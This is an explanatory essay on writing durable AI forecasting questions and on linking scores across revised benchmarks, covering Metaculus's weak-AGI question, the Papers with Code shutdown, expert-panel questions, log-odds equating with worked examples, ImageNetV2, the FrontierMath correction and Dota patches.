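- A panel of experts judged, with 95% confidence, that a neural model's performance on another benchmark was equally impressive.

Lagerros and Goldhaber rated the question's robustness as "high". The two panel rules protect it if people lose interest in DeepMind's tasks, but all three rules leave gaps that a forecaster could exploit or that could confuse a resolver.

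The rule about a reported score doesn't define "credible", so it is unclear whether a developer's own announcement would count. It also doesn't specify whether a neural model may use other software. A model that only translated each problem for an algebra program might reach 70% with little mathematical ability of its own. Lagerros and Goldhaber acknowledged that when many people compete on a benchmark, the highest score tends to overstate progress, because some of the winner's advantage comes from overfitting to those particular tasks rather than from the underlying skill. They had no good general remedy, and the panels can't fix the problem because they can add a "Yes" but can't overturn a reported score.

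The rule about a competent lab sets no limit on time or money, and the deadline could apply either to the panel's judgement or to the hypothetical model. As with other feasibility questions, the simplest fix is to have the panel consider only models that existed at the deadline.

"Equally impressive" is the loosest phrase. It doesn't require the other benchmark to test mathematics, so a panel could accept a remarkable result in translation or chess. The risk of a wrong "Yes" also grows with the number of possible substitutes. If a panel considers 20 other benchmarks and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance of at least one wrong "Yes" is about 18%. The author should list the acceptable substitutes in advance, or at least require that they test school mathematics at a similar level.

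Any of the rules can produce a "Yes" at any time, so a panel could answer "Yes" while people were still using DeepMind's tasks and the best model had scored 60%. It would be safer to apply the rules in order. The resolver would first look for an eligible score, then have someone run the test if there was none, and turn to a panel only if the test could no longer be run. The rules should also say how the panel reaches a joint verdict.

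### Definitions with a date

The meaning of words in a question can change, just as benchmarks can. Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) provides a shared set of versioned definitions for question writers. A writer adds a tag such as `ai-dict-v0.3.0` to the question to identify the release it uses. The editors can then improve a definition for future questions without changing the meaning of open ones.

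The dictionary calls a job "automatable" if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee with at most six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times that employee's cost. If a later release of the dictionary cut the multiple to 10, some jobs would stop being automatable even though no machine had become worse. If a 2019 question had no version tag, its resolver would have to guess which multiple the forecasters had in mind. Parallel's *Open Problems* suggests putting such numbers into the question itself. For example, "HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000)" would stand for high-level machine intelligence that outperforms employees in 95% of occupations, with the same training and cost limits.

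A tag is useful only if readers can find the release it refers to. Two example tags on the dictionary's home page are for versions 2 and 1.0.4, but the latest release listed there is 0.3.0, so anyone who copied them would be citing definitions that did not exist. Parallel also warns that the Google Docs copy may be out of date and is not a source for resolving questions. The safest course is to cite the exact release and paste the definition into the question.

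The same applies to definitions that outside bodies maintain. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster with an outstanding record discusses a question on how many ride-hailing trips will use vehicles "classified SAE Level 4 or above" in 2027 and 2030. SAE is an engineering body that classifies automated driving. He noticed that he had to forecast both the technology and whether SAE would change its criteria. He checked how consistent SAE had been and felt fairly confident that the definition would hold. The question writer could have made this check unnecessary by adding "as SAE defined it when this question opened".

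### Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

One of the most popular AI questions shows how named tests age. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when someone would announce such a system. The question opened on 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. An early version of its rules, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

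- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", in which judges exchange messages with a person and a program and try to tell them apart
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
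- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

#### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the 2018 finals, which had four judges, four programs and four human participants. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program that fooled half the judges would win silver, but none ever did. In 2019 the organisers replaced the judges with members of the public, and they never held the contest again, so it had already ended when the Metaculus question opened.

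The words "of the type" meant the question could still be resolved, because a similar test could take place without the contest. A later Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), instead depended on the organisers giving out a medal. It opened on 24 September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" on 27 October, presumably because there was no longer a prize to win.

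Because the contest had ended, nobody could observe how strict its judges would have been with newer systems. Metaculus's administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the rule meant "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". This reading is sensible, but it came after people had started forecasting, and informed judges are harder to fool than casual ones.

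The word "reliably" was also a difficulty. If a program imitated people perfectly, each judge would have an even chance of guessing right, so the program would pass, by fooling at least two of the four judges, in only 69% of contests. The rules needed more judges or several contests. Metaculus has since opened a question that doesn't rely on any contest, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), whose title includes the main requirements.

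#### The SAT and the other tests

The College Board also replaced the paper SAT with a shorter digital exam that adjusts its difficulty to the student, abroad in 2023 and in the United States in 2024. This had little effect on the Metaculus question, because its author had specified "a circa-2015-2020 standard SAT exam" and anyone can still show a model images of those older papers.

The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data has aged much worse. Developers now train language models on huge collections of internet text, which probably contain far more than ten exams, and they rarely publish a full list of the contents. A system could therefore get every answer right and still exceed the limit, or stay within the limit without anyone being able to prove it. Metaculus could instead require that the exam used for the test not be in the training data. That would be a better test of mathematics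 but unfair to anyone who had forecast a late date because of the limit.

The Winograd test was meant to rule out systems that relied on statistics from large collections of text, but it was easier than intended. According to the OECD volume, such statistics were far more successful than anticipated, while the full Turing test was clearly too hard for the systems of the time. A question that requires a system to pass both tests can resolve yes only if the system passes the Turing test, so the Winograd condition barely changes the forecast.

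Requiring one system to pass every test again raises the question of whether any developer will try. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which refers to the Metaculus forecast, bet on "No" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Developers have little commercial reason to teach their leading models to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984.

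In late October 2025 the Metaculus forecast was 17 October 2027. By July 2026 it had moved to 23 August 2028, although AI systems had improved a great deal in the meantime. Readers can't tell from the date alone whether forecasters had become less optimistic about the abilities involved or had realised that nobody was preparing to run the tests.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The question can run until 2200, so the rules should also say who replaces him. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system* reproduces the rules of a companion question on Metaculus, which accepts a committee's vote, a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers, whichever comes first. The developers' statement is the weakest of these, since a company may profit from announcing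 that it has built general AI.

### WikiText-103 and the loss of Papers with Code

The source people use to look up a question's answer can also disappear before the question resolves. In December 2020, Metaculus asked what the lowest perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, would be at several future dates (*What will be the state-of-the-art language modelling performance*, 2020). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 15 equally likely words.

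The answers for the first two dates were 15.8 and 14.8, according to Metaculus. By the time the question closed to forecasts in February 2025, developers had largely stopped using WikiText-103 to compare their leading models. The last date was still unresolved, and Metaculus scheduled its resolution for 13 December 2026.

A similar Metaculus question, *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103 be* (2021), covered only models without extra training data. The forecasters' combined estimate for February 2023 was 15.5, and the answer was 14.8. Excluding extra data keeps the comparison fair, but it also rules out most modern language models, whose abilities come largely from such data, so the question would be a poor measure of what AI in general can do.

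The answer also depended on which column of a results table the resolver used. Researchers usually divide such a collection into a validation part, for adjusting their models, and a test part, for the final score. Papers With Code 2's *Language Modelling on WikiText-103* ranks models by validation perplexity, and its best entry from before February 2023 has 15.72. The forecast of 15.5 was slightly too optimistic by that measure but too pessimistic by the official answer of 14.8. The most likely explanation is that Metaculus used test scores. An author who means the test part should specify it in the resolution criteria.

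Papers With Code 2 is a reconstruction of Papers with Code, a site that forecasting questions often cited for the best published result. Some questions from 2023, for example, linked to its MMLU table to ask when Google would overtake GPT-4. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. The site's address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the results tables are gone. Codesota offers itself as a successor, so it has an interest in stressing the loss, but Coursera's *Papers With Code* gives the same month for the shutdown. The original collection had more than 1,500 tables, and its data can still be downloaded.

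The archive is enough to resolve a question about the best score in 2024 if contributors entered that score. For later dates, a resolver must choose between several replacements, which may disagree. Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, is rebuilding the service with AI agents that extract results from papers, and he checks the results himself. Automatic extraction could easily confuse validation scores with test scores, or a model that uses extra data with one that doesn't.

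Question writers should therefore make the original publication the authority and treat a results table as a convenient place to find scores. They can add a second source in case the first disappears, and save a copy of the table when the question opens. These precautions don't help if people stop running the benchmark. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) asked about a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The combined forecast for January 2025 was 80.6, but the question resolved at 69.7, below the range that forecasters had thought most likely. Long texts may have been harder for AI than forecasters expected, or developers may have had little interest in reporting a score.

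### How an expert panel words its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these difficulties by asking about people's future opinions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel, LEAP, which began in June 2025 and regularly answers surveys about AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes from a question that presents slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asks what percentage of LEAP's panelists will choose each one at the end of that year. Another question asks how many panelists will agree that particular weaknesses still seriously limit the best AI systems. In its April and May 2026 survey, the institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists.

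These questions can resolve even if no benchmark survives, because the institute only has to keep the panel going and ask its members. But forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions, and the results are easy to misread. The institute's first report presented 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected this after criticism. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

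The two statements can be very different. Suppose every expert sees a 23% chance that AI will advance so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Their average answer is 23%. It would also be 23% if every expert were certain that exactly 23 panelists in 100 would choose "rapid" whatever happens, which would leave no chance of the whole panel agreeing on rapid progress.

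The choice of scenarios matters as much as the threshold. The critic who quoted the question argued that even its slow scenario describes something close to general AI, which leaves no suitable option for a panelist who expects less progress.

LEAP also has questions with measurable answers, such as what percentage of publications in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, as measured by repeating a particular study. This is a good model for benchmark questions because the rule names a method that anyone can use to produce the answer, even if nobody updates the original study. Questions about future opinions are more useful when no test measures what the question writer wants to know.

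### A weak question and its repair

Ledger-400 is an invented benchmark of 400 private bookkeeping tasks. Reviewers checked a random 100 of them and found eight faulty. An author in a hurry might ask:

"Will AI score 95% on Ledger-400 by 2028?"

A repaired version would be:

"Will any AI model that its developer released to the public by 31 December 2027 score at least 83% on Ledger-400, version 1.2?"

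- The test consists of all 400 tasks in version 1.2. The maintainer and a university named in the question each hold a copy. Later corrections do not count.
- Testers use release 3.0 of the maintainer's harness. The model may use a spreadsheet but not the internet, and may spend at most $5 per task at its developer's list prices.
- The model has one attempt at each task in a run. Its score is the average of three full runs, without rounding.
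- Only scores that the maintainer or the university publishes by 30 June 2028 count. If they have not tested the leading models by 31 March, the question's organisers will pay for tests of up to five, which they choose before seeing any scores.
- A model's score does not count if its developer had access to the tasks or answers before the test.
- If nobody can run version 1.2, three experts named in the question, or their named reserves, decide whether any eligible model would more likely than not have reached 83% under these conditions. They may use results on other bookkeeping tests as evidence.

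The threshold falls from 95% to 83% because about 8% of the tasks are faulty, and a system that solves 90% of the rest will score about 83%. Even if the true share of faulty tasks is 15%, a very good system can still reach 83%.

"By 2028" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. The new wording gives one date for the model's release and a later one for the score, which leaves six months to test a model released in the last week of December. It also specifies a single model instead of "AI", so nobody can combine the best results of several.

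The second copy allows the question to be resolved even if the maintainer shuts down. Specifying the version prevents a later correction to the benchmark from changing the answer. Specifying the harness, tools and spending limit ensures that different testers measure the same thing, and requiring the average of three runs stops a developer from repeating the test until it gets a lucky score.

The weak version would have depended on whether anyone chose to test the leading models. The organisers now pay for testing if nobody else does. At $5 per task, three runs of 400 tasks cost at most $6,000 per model, or $30,000 for five models, excluding the testers' time. Because the organisers choose the models before seeing any scores, they can't pick models to get a particular answer.

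The panel is the last resort, used only if the test itself is gone. Its members decide on the balance of probabilities, which avoids the bias towards "No" that a 95% requirement creates. A strong result on another bookkeeping test may persuade them, but they still have to decide what the model would have scored on Ledger-400.

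## Comparing two benchmark versions through systems run on both

When a new version of a benchmark replaces the one a question names, someone has to work out which score on the new version is equivalent to the old threshold. The most direct way is to run some of the same AI systems, called bridge models, on both versions. Linking means using bridge models, or something else the two tests share, to convert a score on one test into a comparable score on the other. Most of the theory comes from examination boards, which have linked tests for much longer than AI researchers because they set new papers every year and still have to treat candidates from different years alike.

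### Ways to connect two tests

If the average mark falls from one year to the next, an examination board can't tell from the marks alone whether the exam was harder or the candidates weaker. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) describes two common ways to separate these explanations. The board can give the two exams to groups it has reason to think are equally able, or it can add a shared set of questions, called an anchor test, to both exams and use the answers to measure how much the groups differ.

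When neither is possible, the board can adjust for school grades or for marks in another exam. But that exam may also have come in two versions. In simulations by Vařejková and colleagues, first putting the other exam's marks on one scale made the final comparison less biased. An AI tester who adjusts for scores on a third benchmark should also check that this benchmark has not changed.

Equally able groups are rare in AI, since the models tested on a new version are usually newer and stronger than those tested on the old one. Common test-takers are much easier to find. Unlike a person sitting two long exams, a model normally carries no fatigue or learning from the first test to the second. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used more than 3,000 language models as common test-takers. They split each benchmark's questions into sets of at least 100 and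 estimated the questions' difficulty separately in each set. They could then put all the sets on one scale because every model had answered every question.

If the new version keeps some of the old tasks, those can also be used to compare the two versions. The Duolingo English Test changes its questions continually, and *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) connects one quarter's questions to another's through those that appear in both.

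### When two scores are interchangeable

Equating is the strictest form of linking. After a successful equating, nobody should have any reason to care which version a system took. This requires four things:

- The versions measure the same skill. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small repairs and SWE-bench Pro of larger changes, so a model could improve at one much faster than at the other.
- They are equally reliable. Suppose a system can solve 75% of all tasks of a certain type and a question asks for 80%. On a version with 40 tasks the system has about a 30% chance of reaching 80% by luck, but on a version with 400 tasks it has about a 1% chance.
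- The conversion is symmetric. If 90% on the old version becomes 79% on the new, then 79% on the new must become 90% on the old.
- The same conversion holds for every group of test-takers. For AI systems, the groups might be models from different developers.

Brennan (2022) traces a still stricter condition, called equity, to the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1980. Equity requires that, among test-takers with the same true ability, the converted scores have the same distribution as scores on the other version, not just the same average. Two versions with 40 and 400 tasks can't meet this condition, even if their averages match.

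The requirement about groups separates equating from weaker links. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) explains that equating functions are by definition the same for all populations, whereas other links may not be. If two tests measure related but different skills, the best available link is usually a concordance, which matches each score on one test with the score that the same share of a particular group reaches on the other. American colleges use one to compare applicants who took the SAT with those who took the ACT. A concordance is symmetric, but another group of test-takers might produce a different table.

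A prediction is weaker still, and it isn't symmetric. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for a model one standard deviation above average on the old test is 0.8 standard deviations above average on the new one. Predicting the old score from that new score gives 0.64, not 1. Predictions move towards the average because part of any high score is luck or a strength specific to that test. An author who used a prediction to convert a high threshold would therefore set the new threshold too low.

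A corrected version of a benchmark may be similar enough to the original that their scores can be approximately equated. A link between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro would be a concordance at best, and a link between a programming test and a mathematics test would be only a prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose a question asks when a system will score 90% on the old version of a benchmark, and the maintainers have just released a harder version. The tester should first choose bridge models from several developers, with a wide range of scores that includes some near 90%. The tester then runs each model on both versions with the same harness and spending limit, because a better harness on the new version would make that version look easier than it is.

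Say three bridge models score 20%, 50% and 80% on the old version and 10%, 30% and 60% on the new. They lose 10, 20 and 20 points, or about 17 on average. Subtracting 17 points from every score would put a model with 5% on the old version below zero on the new, so percentage points are a poor scale for this purpose. Log-odds avoid the problem. The odds of a score are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

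log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Bridge model | Old score | New score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | −1.39 | −2.20 | −0.81 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 0.00 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 | −0.98 |

The mean shift is −0.88. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and 2.20 − 0.88 = 1.32, which corresponds to about 79%. Equivalently, the shift multiplies the odds by about 0.41, so 9 to 1 becomes 3.7 to 1.

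The last step is to report the link error, the uncertainty that the linking itself adds. The three shifts have a standard deviation of 0.089, and dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of 0.052. With only three models, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors (0.22) either way, instead of the usual two. The interval for the converted log-odds therefore runs from about 1.10 to 1.54, which corresponds to a converted threshold between about 75% and 82%.

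This interval applies to the threshold, which depends on the average shift. It is too narrow to predict a particular system's score, because systems differ in how much their scores shift. A model that scored exactly 90% on the old version could plausibly score anywhere from 71% to 85% on the new one.

The calculation also assumes that the shift is the same at every level of ability, but in the table it grows from −0.81 for the weakest model to −0.98 for the strongest. The tester can allow for this by letting the spread of the log-odds differ between versions. The standard deviation is 1.39 on the old version and 1.30 on the new, a ratio of 0.94, so the conversion becomes

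new log-odds = −0.88 + 0.94 × old log-odds.

The threshold is then about 77%. But three points are barely enough to fit a line, and the 95% interval widens to 63–86%.

The data don't show whether 79% or 77% is the better answer for an old score of 90%, because the strongest bridge model scored 80% on the old version. Both figures depend on the pattern continuing above that score. One more bridge model with an old score near 90% would help more than several with scores near 50%.

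For school exams, Vařejková and colleagues treat a difference between two conversions as important if it exceeds half a reported mark. On a benchmark reported in whole percentages, that limit would be half a percentage point, and the difference between 77% and 79% would be four times as large. A question author can set a higher limit, but should do so before knowing which answer that limit would give.

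### How a link goes wrong

Three bridge models can show similar shifts by chance. If each version had 100 tasks, and success on each task were independent of the others, the shifts would typically vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.35, four times the figure in the example. An interval based on 0.35 would run from 72% to 85%. More bridge models help, but ten models from one developer provide less evidence than ten from different developers, because they may share training data and weaknesses.

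Saturation makes the old scores nearly useless for linking. The log-odds rise by 0.70 between 98% and 99%, a difference of one task in 100, which is as much as they rise between 50% and 67%. At 100% they are infinite. Scores near 0% on a new version that is still too hard cause the same problem, and a model that solves nothing has no finite log-odds. The best time to run bridge models is therefore when a new version comes out, while some older and weaker models are still available. Developers often withdraw old models, so a tester who waits until the old benchmark is saturated may no longer have access to the models that could have linked the versions.

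Training on the old test inflates a model's old score, which makes the new version look harder than it is and the converted threshold too low. Suppose that model C in the example had trained on some of the old tasks and would otherwise have scored 70% on the old version instead of 80%. Its true shift would be −0.44, the mean shift would be −0.70, and 90% on the old version would convert to 82% on the new. Using the inflated score, the tester sets the threshold at 79%, three points lower.

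The hardest failure to fix occurs when a developer's models improve more on some kinds of task than on others. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their overall results suggest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. This unevenness matters only when the two versions of a benchmark have different mixes of tasks, which they often do.

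Suppose the old version is half mathematics and half programming, and the new one is a quarter mathematics and three quarters programming. One developer's model solves 80% of the mathematics and 60% of the programming, and another's solves 60% of the mathematics and 80% of the programming. Both score 70% on the old version, but on the new version the first scores 65% and the second 75%. No single conversion from old scores to new ones can be right for both models, even though every task is sound and the harness is the same.

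Dorans and Holland proposed measures of how serious this is. In outline, the tester works out the conversion separately for each group, compares it with the conversion for everybody, and takes the root mean square of the differences. If the overall conversion were 70%, each developer's conversion would differ from it by five points, so the result would be five points. *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* argues that some dependence on the group is normal in practice, and that the difficulty is deciding when it is large enough to matter. It is usually better for a question author to use the overall conversion with a wider interval than to publish a separate conversion for each developer, because a threshold that depends on who built the system would be hard to defend.

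### Checking individual tasks

An overall shift in scores can hide a few tasks that don't follow the general pattern. Psychometricians look for differential item functioning, which means a question is harder for one group than for another even among people of equal ability. For benchmarks, the groups could be models from different developers, or models trained before and after the tasks became public. Testers can use a similar check to find tasks whose difficulty changed when someone reworded or translated them.

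Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, carried out such a check on translated benchmarks. For one of them, they ran 102 models on 250 mathematics word problems in 11 languages. They chose as anchors the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They used the anchors to measure how much harder each language was overall, subtracted that difference, and tested whether each remaining problem had become easier or harder in translation.

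Testing 200 perfectly stable tasks at the usual 5% significance level produces about ten false alarms. Dhar and colleagues used a standard correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged problems. They found that the instability came from specific problems rather than a general effect of the language. Some problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved through most of the ranking.

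They chose as anchors the problems that were stable in the data and then judged the other problems against them, which is slightly circular. If the same fault had affected most of the problems, the anchors would have shared it and the check would have missed it. When a benchmark's maintainers publish a list of the tasks they left unchanged, those tasks make better anchors.

Jewsbury and colleagues remove unreliable anchors automatically. They calculate a provisional link, drop the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and link again, up to five times. They require the anchors to be stable only as a group, because they consider it unrealistic to expect every anchor to keep exactly the same difficulty. They then repeat the linking on 200 plausible sets of values for the questions' difficulty and other properties, so that the final results reflect uncertainty about the link.

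These methods need many test-takers, and only a handful of models are near the frontier at any time. With three bridge models, a tester can't tell a faulty task from a coincidence. The tester can still do a cruder check by leaving out one bridge model at a time and repeating the calculation. In the worked example, the converted threshold stays between 78% and 80% whichever model is left out. If removing one developer's models moved it by ten percentage points, the tester would know that the link depended on them.

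### ImageNet and its second test set

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was one of the most important benchmarks of the 2010s. A program had to name the object in each picture. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their programs on the same test images for almost ten years. To see how the programs would do on new images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) created a new test set, which became known as ImageNetV2, and reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took 10,000 pictures from the original source, the photo site Flickr, and from a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels using the original instructions.

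Every program did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, although that program dropped to third and the one that had been fourth moved up to first.

The drop would have mattered more to a forecaster than the ranking. ImageNet researchers also used a more generous score, which gives credit if any of a program's five best guesses is right. By this measure, the winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest scored 93% on the original images. The best program of 2018 scored 96% on the original images but only 90% on the new ones, close to the 2013 winner's 89% on the originals. A question about when a program would pass 92% could therefore have resolved in 2014 or still been open in 2018, depending on which set of images its author meant.

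Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first was luck in the choice of images, but with 10,000 images this would move a score by only about one point, too little to explain the drop. The second was that programs had been tuned to the old images. This would have inflated the scores of later programs most, because researchers had had longer to tune them. But later programs kept their advantage on the new images, where each extra percentage point on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points. That left the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest images they had collected, the programs recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

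The ImageNet results are also a good test of linking by log-odds. Recht and colleagues list eight programs whose original scores range from 35.1% to 82.9%. In log-odds, all eight shifted by between −0.50 and −0.62, so a single shift describes them fairly well. But the stronger programs have slightly larger shifts, even though most of them lost fewer percentage points. The evidence against tuning is therefore somewhat weaker in log-odds than in percentages.

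Three of the weaker programs can serve as bridge models for the strongest:

| Program | Original images | New images | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | −0.53 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | −0.50 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | −0.57 |

Applying the bridge models' mean shift to the best program's 82.9% gives an estimate of 73.9%, with a 95% interval of 72.3% to 75.6%. The program actually scored 72.2%, so the estimate was only 1.7 points too high, even though the program was almost nine points above the strongest bridge model. The actual score was still just outside the interval, which allows only for link error and not for differences between individual programs. Conditions were also favourable, because the same team had deliberately copied the original procedure and every program did the same simple task.

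### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Tiers 1–3 are the easier part, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version a month later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42% and reported that models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher.

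According to the list of changes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the correction affected both parts:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 |

In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The best scores on the old version had been far lower. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site that had not confirmed how the test was run, reported 52% and 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Both the model and the problems had changed, so the differences of 35 and 48 points don't show how much models improved.

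By a rough calculation, the correction may account for much of the difference on Tiers 1–3. Only 172 of the 300 original problems, or 57%, needed no correction. If GPT-5.5 Pro had failed every faulty problem, its 52% would mean it solved about 91% of the sound ones, slightly above Fable 5's score on the corrected set. On Tier 4 the same assumption gives about 65%, so Fable 5's 88% would still be a considerable improvement. The assumption is probably too strong, since a model may sometimes get credit on a faulty problem. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mistake in the statement of one public problem. Several models had correctly solved that problem as written, and the grader presumably marked them wrong.

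#### Why a constant shift does not fit a correction

The ImageNet programs lost about the same amount in log-odds at every level of ability. Faulty answer keys cap the score, so they lower a stronger model's log-odds more. Suppose again that models fail every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3. A model that can solve half of the sound problems scores about 29% on the old version, and one that can solve 90% scores about 52%. If each model did as well on the corrected problems as on the sound ones, correction would raise the weaker model's log-odds by 0.91 and the stronger model's by 2.13. A tester who used only the weaker model to link the two versions would convert the stronger model's 52% to 73%, instead of 90%.

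After a correction, it is therefore better to compare models on the unchanged tasks. The 203 unchanged FrontierMath problems are an anchor test that needs no statistical link, because a model's answer to each of them means the same in both versions. If a model solved 60% of them in 2025 and its successor solves 85%, the correction can't explain the difference. Most of the problems are private, so outsiders can't make this comparison unless Epoch AI publishes each model's score on the unchanged part. The unchanged problems may also be easier on average than the corrected ones, so a high score on them could overstate how well a model does on the whole set.

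#### Which old scores can serve as a bridge

Because Epoch AI could compare rankings, it must have scores for at least some models on both versions. Both published descriptions list the same prompt, tools and limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which removes one common source of error. However, the history of the old scores also matters to the comparison.

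In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the token limit tenfold because models were running out more and more often, but it reran only a selection of recent strong models. A model that wasn't rerun had only a tenth of the new budget on the old version, so if it now took the new version, its rise would come partly from the larger budget. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the existing answers. The other had faulty wording, and Epoch AI retested only models that had scored above 10%. Each of the 48 private Tier 4 problems is worth about two points, so one correction can noticeably change a low score.

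Failed connections can also lower a score. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 answers on Tier 4 counted as wrong only because the connection to the model kept failing. It scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had solved all three. When a bridge model has missing answers, a tester should either rerun it or leave those problems out on both sides of the comparison.

OpenAI's published results would be a poor substitute for Epoch AI's. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons why the two differ, including a stronger harness, more computing power and a different subset of problems.

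OpenAI's models should also be checked for signs of training on the benchmark, because the company commissioned the 300 original problems and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50 of them. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but comparing scores before and after the correction could reveal signs of it. A model that had memorised wrong answers would get credit for them on the old version and lose it on the new, so its score would rise by less than the scores of similar models from other developers. The similar rankings are mildly reassuring, although they would not reveal a small effect.

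The correction creates a problem for questions such as Manifold's, which asks when AI will score at least 85% on FrontierMath. If systems could pass almost none of the faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old Tiers 1–3 was around 57%, so no system that gave mathematically correct answers could have reached 85%. No score on the new version corresponds to 85% on the old one, so linking the two versions can't give an equivalent threshold. If the question's author meant 85% of a sound set of problems, it makes sense to apply 85% directly to the corrected version, where Fable 5 had already passed that threshold by June 2026.

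## Comparing algorithms across versions of a game

In 2019, Lagerros and Goldhaber used the example of whether anyone could compare agents trained on a new version of Dota with OpenAI Five. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls a character called a hero. Valve, the game's developer, keeps releasing new versions, or patches, that change the map, the items and the heroes' abilities.

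Bridge models can link two sets of questions because the same models answer both. In Dota the result also depends on the opponent, and a patch can make the opponent stronger or weaker.

### The agent and the algorithm

An agent is a finished player, such as a trained neural network. An algorithm is the procedure that trains it. OpenAI Five, for example, is an agent. Its algorithm was a form of reinforcement learning in which the network played against copies of itself and became more likely to take actions that earned rewards.

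A patch can stop an agent from working. OpenAI Five received around 16,000 values describing the game at each step, and none of them represented a newly added item. Even if an engineer adds values for the item, the agent has not trained with it. But anyone with the code and enough computers can still use the algorithm to train another agent on the patched game.

"How well does OpenAI Five play the current version?" is a question about old software, which will probably play worse with every patch. To measure progress in AI methods, a forecaster should ask how well an agent trained on the current version with OpenAI's algorithm would play.

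OpenAI did something in between. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe how they changed the agent during training, which they called "surgery". When they added a new input to the network, they gave it a weight of zero so that the agent would at first choose the same actions as before. Further training then changed the weight if the input was useful. They performed more than 20 surgeries in ten months, during which the game had three major patches. An agent trained this way has practised on versions of the game that no longer exist, so a rival that starts from scratch on the latest patch has not had the same training.

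### What to hold equal

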